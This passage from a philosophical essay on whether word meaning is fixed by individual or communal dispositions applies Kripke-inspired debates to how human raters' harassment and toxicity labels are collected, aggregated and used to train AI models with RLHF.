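Hattiangadi and the philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept that meaningful words have conditions of correct application, but deny that these conditions impose any duty. Suppose a violent man asks Ana whether her friend is at home, and Ana says no to protect the friend. "At home" applies to the friend, so Ana's answer is false, but she has not misused the words, because her lie depends on their having their usual meaning. If she did something wrong, it was deceiving him, which she could also have done by shaking her head.

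A defender of the duty can say that other duties outweigh it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Whiting holds that meaning permits speakers to apply a word correctly and obliges them not to apply it incorrectly, but that other considerations can override these permissions and obligations. Ana would then have broken a minor obligation to meet a major one. But it is hard to see what the minor obligation adds to the ordinary reasons for telling the truth. If it adds nothing, a dispositional theorist only has to explain a word's extension, though that is still difficult.

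Allan Gibbard takes a middle position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, he holds that the concept of meaning is normative but the property of meaning is not. On this view, someone who says what Ana means by a word would be claiming something about how she ought to use it, but the property he ascribes to her could still be a natural one.

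A community's shared disposition does not by itself supply the duty. The fact that nine raters are disposed to say no to the joke concerns how they respond, not how they should respond, and the same is true of Ana's disposition to say yes. Members of a community also correct, scold and dismiss one another, but the duties they create in this way need not match the meanings of words. If Ana's employer ordered her to label every rhyming message "harassing", she might have a contractual duty to do so, but the label would still be false of most rhyming valentines.

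Perhaps the community's norms give words their meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* distinguishes norms that determine meaning from norms that follow from it. Glüer and Wikforss object to the idea that norms determine meaning. If speakers have to grasp a rule to follow it, the rule needs a content, which a further rule would have to determine. If they merely act as the rule requires, calling their behaviour rule-following explains nothing.

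Heck bases a more modest "ought" on what a listener needs. Burge's patient, whom Heck calls Bert, thinks that "arthritis" covers every rheumatoid ailment. His doctor says, "You do not have arthritis in your thigh," and Bert is relieved. Then the doctor tells him that he does have a serious rheumatoid ailment there. Bert might go on speaking in his own way, but if he also interprets other people that way, he will keep forming false beliefs. So he has a reason to conform, as long as he exchanges information with others and wants true beliefs. This reason depends on other speakers but not on a common language. Chomsky can accept it, since he denies only that such norms have any force apart from what a speaker wants.

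### Knowing what one means

Ana seems to know what she means by "harassing" without investigating. In *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, Guardo thinks that this kind of direct knowledge is the real point of Kripke's normativity objection. Suppose Guardo says that analytic philosophers respect Schelling, and a listener thinks he means the German idealist. He can reply at once, without needing evidence, that he meant the American economist Thomas Schelling. But nobody knows in this direct way how she would respond to every pair of enormous numbers, so Guardo concludes that meaning addition cannot consist in being disposed to respond in certain ways. He finds the argument much weaker against the claim that speakers' dispositions determine what a word in the language refers to, because we have no special direct knowledge of reference.

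The communal theory seems to have more trouble explaining how Ana knows what she means. If her colleagues' dispositions fix what she means, she apparently has to ask them to find out. Davidson complained that views like Dummett's and Burge's imply that "people not in the right social swim don't know what they mean".

Burge gave the standard reply in 1988. Applied to Ana, it goes like this:

1. Other people's dispositions help fix what Ana means by "harassing".
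2. When she thinks, "By 'harassing' I mean harassing," she uses the same concept that she expresses with the word.
3. So the same dispositions help fix the content of her thought.
4. So her thought cannot credit the word with a different meaning from the one it has for her.

If Ana's community had used the word more broadly, both her word and her thought about it would have been broader, and they would still have matched. She doesn't have to check how her colleagues are disposed to use the word to know what she means by it, just as she doesn't have to analyse a glass of water to know that there is water in it.

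Defenders of the individual theory can give Guardo the same answer. He assumes that if meaning addition consists in having certain dispositions, Ana can know directly that she means addition only if she knows directly what each disposition is. But people knew about water long before they knew it was H2O. Guardo would probably reply that the comparison isn't decisive, because meaning something is a conscious state and water is not.

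The standard reply gives Ana rather little knowledge. She can be certain that by "harassing" she means harassing and still not know whether her word covers the joke. The reply also secures only her knowledge of what she means now. Suppose she moves to another pool, where everyone calls mocking jokes harassing, and over the years her word comes to mean what theirs does. She may never notice the change. If someone then asks what she meant in an old report, she will answer with a concept she did not have when she wrote it. This is awkward for the reply because Kripke's sceptic began by asking about past meaning.

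People can also misjudge what they say in their own idiolects. Heck mentions a hospital sign that apparently read, "No eye-injury is too trivial to ignore." Whoever wrote it presumably wanted patients to take small injuries seriously, but it literally means that patients may ignore every eye injury. The writer would have been wrong about the sentence even if no one else spoke the same language. Jackman goes further and argues that self-knowledge causes more problems for individualists than for their opponents.

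### When a mistake becomes the meaning

The English word "bead" comes from an Old English word for a prayer. People counted prayers on a rosary, and some who heard that a man was counting his beads took "beads" to mean the little balls. Lassiter imagines a boy, Karl, who makes this mistake when his mother uses the word. Neither ever finds out, because whenever either of them talks about beads, both meanings fit the situation. Karl then teaches the word to other children. Today, it would be a mistake to use "bead" to mean a prayer.

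The theories disagree about when the new use became correct. Suppose it spreads through a village of ten people:

| Villagers who use "bead" for the balls | Individual theory (Warren's version) | Communal theory (majority rule) | Lassiter's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct for Karl | Mistaken | Mistaken if Karl would accept his mother's correction |
| 4 | Correct for those four | Mistaken | Correct among the four if they defer to one another |
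| 6 | Correct for those six | Correct for everyone | Depends on whom each speaker would defer to |
| 10 | Correct for everyone | Correct for everyone | Correct unless they would defer to outsiders |

On the individual theory, each villager who steadily uses "bead" for the balls means the balls by it, so a new meaning is spreading through the village, not a mistake. On the communal theory, the new use is a mistake until most of the village adopts it. When the sixth of the ten villagers changes over, the four who still use "bead" for prayers become mistaken, although their own use hasn't changed. Lassiter thinks it would be absurd to set the threshold at any specific number. A communal theorist could answer that the change is gradual, and that for a while the word has no settled meaning.

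The sceptical solution needs no turning point. The villagers gradually stop correcting children like Karl and start correcting those who use "bead" for prayers, but no fact about meaning explains the change. Pettit's speakers would look for interference once they noticed a discrepancy, but Karl and his mother never notice one.

Lassiter holds that the new use becomes correct when those who share it begin to see themselves as a separate group and defer to one another. They may still accept correction when they talk to their elders, much as people switch between dialects. Heck's criticism of the philosopher Alexander George raises a worry about this view. George suggested that a speaker is wrong about a word in her own idiolect if talking to others would lead her, on reflection, to change her use of it. Heck points out that George then cannot say she should change because she is wrong, since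 she counts as wrong only because she would change. The same seems true of Karl on Lassiter's view. Lassiter could reply that he is explaining our judgements about correct use, not giving Karl a reason to change.

### Letting later usage count

Jackman thinks later usage can also help settle what people meant earlier, a view he calls temporal externalism. We often read later developments back into what earlier speakers said. Archimedes, for example, had a Greek word for gold but not the chemistry to distinguish gold from everything that looks like it. Lassiter would ask how Archimedes would have responded to modern chemistry. For Jackman, what later speakers actually did with their words can matter too. He bases this view, like his view of communal use, on how speakers understand their language, and he adds that speakers think even a whole community can be mistaken about its own language.

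Suppose the ten raters are split over message 5, but three years later, after much discussion, they agree that whether a message is harassing depends on how it affects its recipient. "Harassing" then clearly covers message 5. On the communal theory with majority rule, nothing settled whether the word covered the message when Ana first said yes. Jackman can say that her yes was already true. He can also say that she may have been right in her campaign against mocking jokes on Monday, when most of her colleagues still disagreed with her, if their later use develops the practice they shared then.

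Later events could affect what Ana means now without changing anything in her head. Similarly, later events can make a skirmish the first battle of a long war without changing what happened in the skirmish. Ana cannot know how usage will develop, but she cannot survey all her contemporaries either, and Jackman thinks the same replies about self-knowledge work in both cases.

It is harder to say which later uses count. People once used "meat" for food in general, and it would be odd to say they were wrong to call bread meat because their descendants used the word more narrowly. Jackman can appeal to his notion of equilibrium to distinguish this case from that of people who called whales fish. Their own beliefs about fish gave them a reason to stop, while people who called bread meat had no comparable reason.

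Sometimes, though, speakers' earlier use and beliefs allow the use of a word to develop in more than one way. The raters might have agreed that the sender's intention is what counts, and the word might then not have applied to message 5. Jackman considers whether a word's meaning stays indeterminate until speakers reach an equilibrium or whether reaching one shows what the word meant all along. On the second view, Ana's yes is true if her side wins the argument and false if it loses, although her reasons are the same either way.

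## What ratings mean when they are used to train AI models

Suppose a company is training an AI model to write messages and hires Ana's pool. The company doesn't want the model to harass anyone, so it asks the ten raters to judge samples of what the model writes. The five messages are among the samples.

### From instructions to reward

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto breaks RLHF into four steps:

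1. Raters judge or rank a model's outputs by some criterion, such as whether they are harmful.
2. If several raters judged the same output, the designers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority rule.
3. The designers use the results to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score.
4. They train the original model to produce outputs that score higher.

Before Ana rates anything, somebody at the company writes instructions. If the instructions are to mark every harassing message, she has to work out what the designers mean by "harassing" or go by what she means by it. She then judges the joke and ticks yes. The company keeps only the tick, so a yes from a rater who is thinking about the sender's intention looks the same as a yes from one who is thinking about the effect on the recipient, and the company combines them as if both raters had answered the same question.

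The reward model also has to score messages that nobody has rated, such as abusive limericks. Ana's verdicts on prose fit both "harassing" and "quarassing", which differ on limericks, so her verdicts do not determine which of the two the model should learn.

Raters often compare two replies instead of labelling one. Designers commonly fit a reward model to such comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula:

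> Probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If nine of the ten raters prefer a reply without the joke to one with it, and there are no other data, the best-fitting difference between the reward model's scores for the two replies is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The difference is 0 whenever the raters split five to five, including when all ten are guessing or when five take "better" to mean funnier and the other five take it to mean kinder. Some newer methods train directly on the same comparisons, without a separate reward model.

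### The designers' usage as a third candidate

Ana's own dispositions or her community's could fix what she means by "harassing", as discussed earlier. Written instructions add a third possibility, which is how the people who wrote them use the word. At work, Ana may follow their use, as Burge's patient follows his doctors' use of "arthritis".

Designers differ in how precisely they define the words that raters apply. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive definitions. Under the prescriptive approach, designers write detailed guidelines so that every rater interprets a word the same way, and they treat any remaining disagreement as noise or misunderstanding. Designers who take the descriptive approach leave the word undefined and may want to study the disagreement itself.

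Kirk and colleagues collect examples of the instructions that raters receive. OpenAI researchers working on book summaries even told raters that the present tense was preferable. Anthropic researchers studying harmful output declined to define "harmful" and left it to the raters. Google's team for the chatbot LaMDA based its definition of safety on the company's published principles but also told raters to use their common sense. A team at Baidu defined terms such as "coherence" and "safety" precisely, but its raters still showed little agreement.

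A company would need to explain what it means by "harassing", whereas some words hardly need a definition. Kirk and colleagues mention a Polish dictionary of 1745 that explained "horse" by saying that everyone can see what a horse is.

In a passage that Coyne quotes, the researchers behind OpenAI's InstructGPT say openly that the standard was their own: "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Written guidelines leave some cases open, so if Ana isn't sure whether a mocking joke demeans its recipient, she can ask a designer.

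The designers' usage could also settle what Ana's rating means, but this isn't a new kind of theory, because something must settle what the designers mean too. If that is each designer's own dispositions, this is the individual theory applied to the designers instead of Ana. If it is their shared dispositions, this is the communal theory with a very small community. Either way, the designers may disagree about the joke or may never have thought about one like it.

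A rater can also follow instructions without deferring to the people who wrote them about what a word means. Suppose the guidelines don't count mocking jokes as harassing. Ana might conclude that she had misunderstood the word. But she might instead think, "It's harassing, but the company doesn't count it," and tick no. In that case her word still covers the joke, and the company learns from her tick only that the joke does not break its policy. A dispositional theorist who looked only at her ticks would wrongly exclude the joke from the extension of her word.

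Coyne suggests several ways to word a question to a rater, and the differences matter. The table adapts them to the joke, assuming Ana knows the policy and how her colleagues vote.

| Question | What the answer is about | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this joke harassing? | The joke | Yes |
| Does it count as harassing under company policy? | What the designers have decided | No |
| Would most people here find it harassing? | Other people's views | No |
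| Should the model be able to write it? | What the company should allow | No |

Ana can give all four answers without contradicting herself and without changing what she means by "harassing".

### Three roles for raters

Coyne asks what a company should do with a rater's judgement. His distinction concerns the role of ratings, not what fixes their meaning, so it is compatible with either the individual or the communal theory.

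Coyne says that raters may have one of three roles. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. (Coyne calls this the "extension" model, which is unrelated to the extension of a word.) They may provide evidence, either about some fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority to help decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it affects. Coyne compares a pool of raters with this authority to a "mini-legislature".

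The roles differ most clearly when the designers think a rater is wrong. If her role is to extend their judgement, they can overrule her. If she is providing evidence, it would be irrational for them to ignore it, though they may find other evidence stronger. If the pool of raters has authority, the designers have a reason to act on its verdict even if they remain unpersuaded.

Coyne draws consequences for how a company should run the pool:

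| Role | Whom to select | How to check them | How to combine verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to answer as the designers would | Compare their answers with the designers' or with one another's | One verdict per item is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Compare their answers with one another's | One verdict per item is usually enough |
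| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Do not expect agreement | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Do not expect agreement | By a fair rule, perhaps majority rule |

InstructGPT's designers preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, which fits the first role. In 2022, an Anthropic team let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, without selecting them for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne therefore thinks the team was treating ratings as evidence. His example of authority is "jury learning", a method that lets its user decide which groups' judgements should count and in what proportions.

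A company can defeat its own purpose by mixing the roles. If it chooses Ana as part of a representative sample and then dismisses her for disagreeing with the designers, the sample is no longer representative. But some combinations make sense. For example, designers who want to follow the community's view of harassment should look for raters who know the community rather than raters who resemble the designers.

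Instructions can also leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's designers told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne thinks a rater who reads this will not know whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or her own. He suggests such instructions may partly explain why raters often agree so little. If so, some of the apparent disagreement in the data comes from raters answering different questions.

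### How the roles bear on the joke and the split message

Only Ana calls the joke in message 2 harassing. Suppose the raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, and the designers would agree with her. On the simple communal theory, if the community is the pool of raters, Ana has misapplied the word, even though she is the only rater who has given the designers what they wanted. On the individual theory, her "yes" is true in her own sense of "harassing", but this helps the designers only if they use the word in the same sense.

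If the raters are there to provide evidence about whether the joke is harassing, the designers might rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, as Coyne notes. For example, if three raters each independently have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will be right 78.4% of the time, and a larger pool will be right more often. But the theorem assumes that the raters are all answering the same question. On Warren's version of the individual theory, Ana and her colleagues are answering different questions, so her colleagues' nine noes are no evidence against her yes.

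On the simple communal theory, the raters are answering the same question. If the pool is the whole community, its majority cannot be wrong, because its dispositions determine what the word covers, so the designers are not weighing evidence about some further fact when they count the votes. If the community is larger, for example all English speakers, the pool is a sample, and its nine "no" votes are evidence of how everyone else would respond. Evidence about how the community uses the word is then also evidence about whether the joke is harassing, although Coyne treats evidence about facts and evidence about a community's views as different things.

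Coyne recommends consulting the community about offensiveness because he thinks community standards determine what is offensive. This claim is about offensiveness, not about the meaning of the word "offensive", so someone could accept it and still think that Ana's own dispositions determine what her word "offensive" means.

The raters split evenly on message 5. If their role is to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can decide the case themselves. If the company wants to know what the community thinks, it can record 50% without a tie-break. But if it wants evidence about whether the message is harassing, the communal theory implies that there may be no fact to find, because "harassing" neither covers the message nor excludes it. Coyne advises relying on the designers' judgement or the raters' authority instead when reasonable people persistently disagree on a question and no independent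 standard exists.

If the raters have authority, the company needs a rule for ties. It might let the model write a message only if more than half the raters would allow it, which would exclude message 5. This rule settles what the model may do, but not what "harassing" means. The company should also choose the question carefully. If it asks whether the message is harassing, raters who mean different things by the word will be voting on different proposals. If it asks whether the model should be able to write the message, they can vote on the same proposal whichever theory of meaning is true.

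### Does keeping disagreement make a model less toxic?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when designers keep disagreement in the data. They recruited 1,095 people online in the United States and Germany. Each person read five exchanges with a model, all related to gender, and rated the model's responses on five 5-point scales, including one for toxicity. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 exchanges, with about three raters for each. On average, raters of the same exchange disagreed in 85% of cases.

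The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini scored how toxic the trained models' responses were. The last column of the table shows the change in that score compared with the untrained models, pooled across all seven. The middle columns show the same five methods applied to Ana's pool, treating every yes as a 5 and every no as a 1.

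| Method | Joke | Split message | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | One 5, nine 1s | Five 5s, five 1s | −0.242 |
| Average and round | 1 (from 1.4) | 3 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | No majority | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater's answer | 5 if Ana came first, otherwise 1 | 5 or 1 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | Dropped | Dropped | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating produced a reduction about 53% larger than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that designers should not discard as noise.

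Keeping every rating also gives a model more data to learn from. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, but reducing each exchange to one verdict leaves at most 1,761, and keeping only unanimous exchanges leaves far fewer. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because averaging also leaves one number per exchange and did almost as well as keeping everything. Averaging doesn't preserve disagreement, however. It turns the split over message 5 into a 3, which none of the ten raters chose. The experiment therefore supports avoiding majority votes more strongly than it supports keeping each rater's verdict separate.

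The researchers mention other limits. They studied only two countries, and their sample had too few conservatives, older adults and members of gender minorities. They also relied on a model to judge toxicity, although its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

Even a larger experiment of this kind could not decide between the theories of meaning, because both are compatible with this result and would also have been compatible with the opposite one. On the individual theory, a dissenting rating may be true in the rater's own sense of "toxic". On the communal theory, it may be a mistake, but a model may still learn from it, since a response that three raters out of ten wrongly call toxic is probably closer to being toxic than one that nobody calls toxic.

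The measure of success also presupposes a standard of toxicity. A lower score means the responses were less toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standard, which roughly matched that of the experts who checked it. If people mean different things by "toxic", a lower score does not show that the responses became less toxic in everyone's sense. In the same study, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The ratings alone do not show whether men and women meant different things by the word or meant the same thing and disagreed about the responses.

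### Raters who have no settled view

All the methods in the table assume that each rating expresses something the rater thinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not. They treat a rating as a measurement, which can go wrong if there is nothing to measure. In their notation, a rater's preference about an item can be 1, 0 or ∅, where ∅ means she has none. If a form offers only yes and no, a rater without a preference still has to tick one.

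Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a long tradition of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that some people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other people form an opinion only when asked, and that opinion depends on what the question brings to mind.

The researchers looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a collection of ratings of AI responses. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, as absent preferences. They attributed 14 to preferences formed on the spot, as when someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed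 four to confusion or inattention and thought one showed a real but unsettled preference.

These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. The researchers also had to judge for themselves whether a response gave anyone a reason to have a preference. Still, it is hard to believe that the person who rated the greeting had a steady view of its quality.

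Asking raters the same question again can show whether they disagree or have no view. The five-to-five split over message 5 could come from five raters who would always say yes and five who would always say no. It could also come from ten raters who are in effect tossing a coin, since ten coins land five heads and five tails about a quarter of the time. If the company asks again a month later, all ten raters will repeat their answers in the first case. In the second, about five will, and the chance that all ten will is 1 in 1,024.

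Repetition does not help with the joke, because Ana and her colleagues are already consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about "helpful". One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical, and each may be consistent. To find out whether raters interpret the word differently, designers would have to interview them or use statistical tests that compare how different groups respond to particular items. Ghafouri and colleagues say the designers should then improve the question. This is sensible if the designers have one meaning in mind, but it doesn't show that any rater has misused the word.

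On Warren's version of the dispositional theory, the extension of a rater's word has a gap where she has no stable disposition. If Ana is rested and attentive and still says yes to a message about half the time, her dispositions neither put the message in the extension of her word nor exclude it. Her ticks on that message are then neither correct nor incorrect in her own sense of the word. The word still has a meaning, because her dispositions settle many other messages.

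Steady influences on a rater's verdicts can be a problem for the theory. In PluriHarms, another set of ratings, one person scored two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0 for harm, although the requests differed only in wording. Perhaps that person's verdicts depend reliably on the wording. A theorist who counted both dispositions would have to say that the person's word "harmful" covers one request and not the other, which seems wrong. The theorist would need a reason to discount one of the dispositions, just as they need a reason to discount Ana's verdicts when she is tired.

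The communal theory depends less on any one rater. If Ana has no stable disposition about a message but most of her community does, the community's disposition determines whether her guess is true. Because the theory counts dispositions rather than ticks, a five-to-five vote among people who are guessing suggests that the community has no disposition on the matter, not that it is divided.

A rater can also understand a word without having a preference about the responses it describes. She may know exactly what "polite" means and have no view about which of two polite greetings is better. She may also be certain that a message is harassing without caring whether the model writes it.

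A company might respond by removing inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing this with the PluriHarms data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the raters had scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the others made the verdicts stricter. In simulations with panels of five, the verdict changed for 17 prompts with only the more consistent half and for 11 with only the less consistent half.

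These figures show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the stricter verdicts are better. The researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme with how much they varied among prompts chosen at random. Someone who notices real differences between two prompts about animal cruelty will also give them different scores, and this measure counts that variation as inconsistency. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting raters in this way would produce a better reward model.

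Whether the company should filter raters at all depends on their role. If they provide evidence, it is reasonable to ignore guesses. But if they have authority, a rater who guesses may still be entitled to her vote, just as a citizen who chooses a candidate by tossing a coin is entitled to hers.

### Continuing correction and a frozen record

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's puzzle to language models. A model's training data take the place of a speaker's past use and are also finite. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, adds only finitely many further cases, so success on it cannot show that the model has learnt addition rather than some function like quus.

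An experiment by Barman and colleagues shows that a model can give correct answers without correctly following a rule. They gave several models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. One model, Qwen3-32B, got 90 of 100 sums right when the numbers had five digits, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35 digits, it got 39 of 100 right. The researchers chose tasks such as arithmetic because the correct continuation is known, and they do not claim to have settled how models extend words to new cases in ordinary language.

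They also consider whether shared practice answers the sceptic. They write that a speaker is "held to a rule by an ongoing practice", whereas a model under test faces "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They attribute to Kripke the view that an extension is correct because it survives the community's practice of correction. This view is closer to the communal theory than to the sceptical solution as Miller reads it, but their contrast between speakers and models does not depend on this reading of Kripke. They add that even if practice fixes which extension is correct, it does not explain what enables a speaker or a model to get it right.

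The contrast is more between a practice and a test than between people and models. A pupil taking an exam is also marked against a fixed list of answers. Models also receive continuing correction, since raters correct them during training and a company can collect new ratings and train them again.

The dialect insult in message 4 shows why the difference matters. Suppose the company turns the pool's verdicts into a benchmark while all ten raters still think the message is harmless. A month later, someone explains the insult, and they all change their minds. The benchmark still lists the message as harmless, so a model that recognises the insult loses a mark. If Ana had been the first to recognise it, she could have told the others what it meant, and they could have corrected their own verdicts instead of hers.
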